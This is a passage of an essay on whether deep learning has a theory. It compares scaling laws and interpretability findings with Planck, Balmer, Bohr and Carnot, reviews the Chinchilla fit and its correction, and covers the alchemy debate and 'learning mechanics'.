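Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the task to three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions from one orbit, with the true force at ten of them, but did not label these numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text must have included many explanations of Newton's law. This test used only five orbits, and newer models may do better.

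In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, its internal map of space was too distorted to give the reliable distances needed to calculate forces.

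Liu and colleagues then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the networks more robust. They used simpler data in which every planet orbited the same sun. A network that could use the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while the reverse was true of a network that could use only the last two. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but too few to fit an ellipse directly.

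The network with the longer view also made better predictions, so ranking the two by accuracy would have favoured the one that worked more like Kepler. A model that predicts well must have learned something that works for those predictions, but we can't tell from its accuracy what it learned or whether that would help with another task. Vafa and colleagues' negative result also calls for caution, because one network's failure to readily use Newton's law doesn't show that transformers can't learn it.

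### Explaining a mechanism and explaining its origin

Researchers can study how a network does something by changing the parts of a single trained network as often as they like. Finding out why training produced that mechanism is harder, because they also have to know what else training could have produced. This usually means training many networks with different data or designs. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions a network could see, and identified one reason why it came to represent forces or ellipses.

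Researchers almost fully understand how the network performs modular addition, but only partly understand why it learned that method. The training penalty on large parameters helps to explain why a compact method replaced the memorized answers. It doesn't explain why the network learned to use trigonometry instead of another compact method, such as starting at one number and counting up by the other.

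Researchers have made some progress in explaining how language models acquire their abilities. Olsson and colleagues changed the design of one-layer models so that induction heads could form in them, and the models then learned from context, which they otherwise never did. Chance also affects how abilities develop. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of training runs with different random seeds, in which most models acquired abilities at similar stages but a few developed quite differently. Experiments like these are usually too expensive to run on the largest models.

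Even explaining the mechanism is much harder in a large model. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer that performed one task. Since 2024, researchers have been able to extract features, like those that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages, from models with billions of parameters. But these features can depend on the random seed used in the extraction, and they cover only part of what a model does.

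Even partial knowledge of a model's internals can help researchers monitor its behaviour. In 2025, Chen and colleagues identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning closely matched changes in the model's behaviour, and the researchers could use the directions to flag training data likely to cause such changes. However, they had to start from a description of a trait to find its direction, so the method is better suited to monitoring behaviour that someone has already thought of than to discovering unexpected abilities.

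## Is this like physics in the early twentieth century?

Boaz Barak told MIT Technology Review that many people in his field compare it to physics in the early twentieth century. He said researchers have many experimental results they don't completely understand, and that "often when you do an experiment it surprises you". He did not predict that a new theory would arrive soon.

Barak argues the point at greater length in an essay, *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*. He writes that many statisticians now go beyond classical methods to study deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), much as twentieth-century physicists had to go beyond classical physics. He also repeats Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different". Physicists often need a completely different theory when the scale changes by several orders of magnitude, and Barak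 thinks the same is true of neural networks, even though the equations for training them look like those for fitting a small statistical model. He compares training a large network to teaching a student mathematics, where exercises on one kind of problem can build representations that help with another.

But Barak strongly suspects that no complete theory of deep learning exists, whereas physicists found a single theory that resolved most of their puzzles.

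### How physicists got from surprises to a theory

In 1900 physicists had a detailed theory of motion, heat and light. They could use it to calculate how much radiation a hot object gives off at each frequency. For a furnace at 1,500 kelvin (about 1,230 degrees Celsius), the classical formula gives a result that is about 5 percent too high for infrared radiation with a wavelength of a tenth of a millimetre, and about 11 million times too high for green light.

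Max Planck found a formula that matched the measurements at every wavelength. It differs from the classical one by a factor of

x / (eˣ − 1), where x = hf / kT

Here f is the frequency, T is the temperature, and h and k are constants. For the infrared radiation, x is about 0.1 and the factor is 0.95. For green light, x is about 19 and the factor is less than one ten-millionth. Planck had the formula in October 1900 and derived it two months later by dividing the energy of the vibrating matter into portions of size hf. He needed this step for the derivation, but nothing in the older theory justified it.

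Another puzzle was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. In 1902 Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light released more electrons but not faster ones. This was hard to explain if light was a wave, because a brighter wave carries more energy. Albert Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers its energy in Planck's portions, so the energy an electron receives depends on the light's frequency.

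Physicists had also known for decades that hydrogen gas glows only at certain sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a rule for the visible ones:

wavelength = 364.5 nm × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3, this gives 364.5 × 9/5, or 656.1 nanometres, close to the measured 656.3 for hydrogen's red line. Setting n to 4, 5 and 6 gives the next three lines to within 0.2 nanometres. Balmer also calculated a fifth line before he learned that others had already measured it. He could not explain why the rule worked.

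Niels Bohr supplied one 28 years later. In 1913 he assumed that hydrogen's electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with an energy proportional to −1/n². When the electron drops from orbit n to orbit 2, it gives off the difference in energy as light, with a wavelength given by

1/wavelength = R × (1/4 − 1/n²)

This is Balmer's rule rearranged, with 4/R in place of 364.5 nanometres. Bohr calculated R from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant. His result was about 6 percent off, within the uncertainty of those quantities at the time. But the permitted orbits were still an assumption, and the model failed for helium, which has two electrons. In 1925 and 1926 Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others replaced it with quantum mechanics.

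### A scaling law beside Balmer's rule

Deep learning's nearest equivalent to Balmer's rule is the scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as models and their training data grow. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results.

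Hoffmann and colleagues used their findings to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each one, or 1.4 trillion in total. With the best current estimates of the constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

1.817 + 482/(70 billion)^0.348 + 2,085/(1.4 trillion)^0.366 ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

Doubling the number of parameters would reduce the second term from 0.081 to 0.064, so the loss would fall by less than 1 percent.

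These are not the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding: Hoffmann and colleagues had printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which makes the third term about 13 percent too large for a typical dataset. The other was that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as they later confirmed. Applied to Chinchilla, the two sets of constants compare as follows:

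| | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that can't be removed (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited parameters | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The totals are similar, but the correction halves the loss that more text could remove. It also makes the formula agree with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, which had already given estimates of about 20 tokens per parameter.

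Their practical advice, to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. Researchers still don't know the constants precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The error is this large partly because a change in β can offset a change in B. The standard fitting method tries 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the range and spacing of those values are chosen by rule of thumb.

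Balmer's rule needs one constant, which is the same for hydrogen everywhere. A scaling law of this kind needs five, and researchers have to estimate them again for a different type of model or text.

### Attempts to derive the law

Bohr's theory let physicists calculate the constant in Balmer's rule. A comparable theory of scaling laws would let researchers calculate the exponents, which determine how fast the loss falls, without first training a series of models. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) made some progress towards such a theory with a simplified model in which power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss.

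Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from measurements of real text. They consider models held back by a shortage of text, with plenty of parameters and computation. The derivation uses two properties of the text:

1. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty that more context could remove is proportional to n^(−u).
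2. Tokens that are further apart are less strongly related. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the relationship is proportional to n^(−c).

In a sample of P tokens, chance produces apparent relationships with a strength of about 1/√P. A model can learn a real relationship only if it stands out from this noise, so n^(−c) has to be larger than 1/√P. This limits the context that the model can use to about P^(1/2c) tokens. Putting that length into the first property gives

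removable loss ∝ P^(−u/2c)

For a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, u was 0.325 and c was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. With that exponent, ten times as much text should let a model use about 3.7 times as much context and remove about 35 percent of the removable loss. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, so ten times as much text should remove about 28 percent. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on different amounts of each text, the loss fell at about the predicted rates.

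This is much closer to Bohr's achievement than a fitted curve is, because no constant was adjusted to make the predictions match. But there are too many possible contexts to count, so the researchers estimated u from the losses of trained networks rather than from text alone. Networks of different designs gave similar values. The useful contexts in the tests were also only a few tens of tokens long, while current models can take in more than 100,000. And the derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks.

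Power laws in text may not be the only cause of scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who found that loss followed a power law even when models trained on artificial data with no explicit power laws.

In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) try to explain scaling laws and emergent abilities with one theory. They define a single measure of performance that depends on the amount of data, the number of parameters and the number of training steps, and ask whether it approaches a limit as all three grow to infinity. In their theory, emergent abilities are the behaviour at this limit, and a scaling law describes how fast a model approaches it. They conclude that the limit exists for networks designed like GPT-2 but not for those designed like GPT-1. Wei and colleagues use "emergent" differently, to describe particular abilities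 in models of finite size. A single measure of performance can't show which abilities a model will gain first.

The same problem affects every scaling law for loss. Physicists could use Bohr's equation to work out where to look for particular lines. Replacing the 1/4 with 1/16 or 1/25 gives lines in the infrared that nobody observed until the 1920s. The Chinchilla formula gives only the average loss over all the text. A developer can use it to forecast that a model twice Chinchilla's size will have a loss of about 1.96, but not whether that model will be able to solve algebra problems in French.

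### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Scaling laws support part of the comparison, because researchers found these regularities before they could explain them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that many physical laws began this way, including those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. Deep learning has also produced surprising experimental results, including grokking, which researchers discovered by accident.

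The comparison is weaker when it comes to what researchers don't know. Physicists in 1900 did not know the laws that govern atoms and had to infer them from light and electricity. Developers know the exact rule for training a neural network because they write it into the code, usually as a version of gradient descent. They can also record every parameter at every step, but they have difficulty working out what billions of these small changes add up to. Turbulence is a better parallel in this respect, since physicists have known the equations for flowing water since the nineteenth century and still struggle to predict what follows from them.

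Hydrogen also didn't change between 1885 and 1913, while developers redesign language models every year. They have added post-training since GPT-3, for example, so a regularity found in that model may not hold for its successors. Simon and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that networks of quite different designs often perform about equally well, and that image generators of different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If networks have enough in common, a theory of one design could still apply after the next redesign. But researchers disagree about how to measure similarity between networks, and their results depend on the measure.

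The biggest difference is that classical physics predicted definite numbers. Some were wrong by a factor of millions, which showed physicists exactly where the theory failed. Most classical bounds on generalization, by contrast, were too loose for any experiment to contradict. The older ideas about learning that experiments did contradict were usually rules of thumb, such as the advice that very large models overfit. Barak's essay gives another example from 1992, when Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that neural networks would need important properties built in by hand to succeed at difficult tasks. They were wrong, but their prediction was a general judgement, so its failure didn't point to a particular flaw in the theory behind it.

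### Alchemy, steam engines and biology

Other researchers have made less flattering comparisons. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers were relying more and more on tricks that worked for reasons nobody understood.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions have almost always preceded the theory that explains them, as the telescope did the theory of optics and the steam engine did thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the theory. He also thought such complaints were dangerous.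 By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the theory offered no guarantees, despite good evidence that the networks worked. He likened this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* suggests that the two disagreed less than it seemed. He said that the problem was teaching rather than theory, and that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let researchers share what they had learned, particularly with newcomers.

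Barak joined the debate a few months later with a blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). He agreed with LeCun that engineers shouldn't limit themselves to methods they can explain. But he argued that for people trying to understand those methods, it makes sense to start with cases that can already be analyzed and extend the theory from there. His own parallel was cryptography, which he said was like alchemy until Claude Shannon and others gave it a mathematical basis.

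Mikhail Belkin, who helped to discover double descent, also compared the field to alchemy when he spoke to MIT Technology Review in 2024. He said that researchers had worked out "certain incantations at midnight after mixing up some ingredients". He and his colleagues had thought they understood the basics of why large networks generalize, until models appeared that could handle 100 languages.

Alchemy is a fair comparison for the trial and error behind many training methods, but it fits the field's measurements less well. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models, and alchemists had nothing like this. Language models also work, whereas the alchemists' methods could not have achieved their main goal of turning other metals into gold.

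The steam engine fits better in some ways, because people built it and kept redesigning it. In 1824 Carnot found a limit that applies to every heat engine, whatever its design. In modern terms, the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is at most

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures in kelvin. An engine that takes in heat from steam at 100 degrees Celsius (373 kelvin) and releases it at 40 degrees (313 kelvin) can turn at most 16 percent of the heat into work. So a changing object of study doesn't rule out a lasting theory. Deep learning has no established equivalent of Carnot's limit. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of a text may limit how fast any model can learn from it, but they also describe an artificial task on which another type of network beats the limit they propose.

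LeCun's examples show that it is normal for a technology to lack a theory at this stage. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, 55 years before Carnot's work. But LeCun chose only inventions that were later explained, so his examples don't show that a theory of deep learning will come.

A theory of these models might instead resemble evolutionary biology. Natural selection is a simple principle, but biologists can't use it to calculate which animals will evolve. They explain an eye or a wing by studying how it works and then reconstructing how it evolved. In his essay, Barak also compares training to evolution, since both produce something very complicated by applying one rule again and again. If he is right, researchers may be able to explain a model's ability to do algebra in French only after they have found it, by examining the mechanism and the training that produced it. Interpretability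 researchers already work roughly this way.

### "Learning mechanics" and its critics

Simon and 13 colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a theory of deep learning is already emerging and will resemble physics. They call it learning mechanics, because mechanics is the study of how forces move objects, and training moves a network through the space of its possible parameters. They see the main obstacle as complexity, since researchers can inspect the design, the training data and the training rule, but these interact in ways that are hard to analyse.

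This is true for someone who trains their own model. Everyone else still knows little about what a model was trained on, because most companies disclose very little about their data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that even with full access, nobody has found a simple description of natural data.

They offer five lines of evidence, each with a parallel in physics:

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
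|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly | Networks with only linear operations | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits in which the mathematics becomes simpler | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws found by experiment | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Rules for adjusting a system's settings | Changing the learning rate with a network's size | Scale models |
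| Behaviour that very different systems share | Similar representations in different networks | Magnets and fluids that change state in the same way |

One of the best results concerns the sharpness of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current parameters. When each training step uses all of the training data, the sharpness typically rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. A calculation with a single parameter w shows why this value is special. Suppose the loss is ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The gradient is sw, and each training step subtracts η times the gradient, which multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1, then 2/η is 20. With a sharpness of 15, w goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 and shrinks toward 0. With a sharpness of 25, it goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and keeps growing in size as it alternates in sign.

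In a real network, these swings push the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down to about 2/η. Researchers can now closely predict the path of the parameters in such experiments, but they still can't explain why the sharpness rises, except in simplified networks. The theory is also less complete for training on small batches of data, which is how developers train language models.

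The most practical result is a method called maximal update parametrization. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and testing many learning rates on a large model is very expensive. With this method, developers adjust the learning rate and the starting parameters according to the network's width, so that the best setting for a small model is close to the best for a large one. Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one. In an interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds his work, he said the method had been used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

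*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical review of the paper posted on an online forum, disputes how useful such theories have been. It describes this method as the field's one notable practical success, and adds that developers could have found it by experiment or with a much simpler argument. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind did not help them with large language models. Neither side offers more than informal reports of what companies do, and companies rarely publish their training methods in enough detail to settle the matter.

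The reviewer also argues that even a successful learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning, because it doesn't try to explain the procedures that any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of what models can do to psychology, which they place furthest from their own work. Simon told Imbue that it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

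So the paper contains little about tasks that are missing from the training data. It ends with ten open problems, and none of them is how to predict which new tasks a model will be able to do. Some are related, such as what a theory of natural data would look like, and whether training favours simple functions and in what sense they are simple. Solving the second would help explain how a network extends a pattern beyond its training data, though the simplest extension isn't always the correct one. Simon and colleagues also ask whether researchers could predict scaling exponents in advance, but those exponents describe only the loss.

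One commenter on the review thought this gap should lead researchers to concentrate on a theory of data. The commenter argued that deep learning theory has become sophisticated, so its failure to explain the best language models suggests that the explanation lies in the structure of their training data. The reviewer replied that the data can't be the whole explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. How a model generalizes also depends on its design and training.

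In the commenter's example, writing a program in Ruby is obviously more like writing one in Python than like designing a jet turbine, so we would expect a model trained on Python to do better at Ruby than at turbines. But nobody knows how to calculate that similarity from the tasks themselves, so researchers can't predict how far a model's skill at one task will carry over to another it wasn't trained on.
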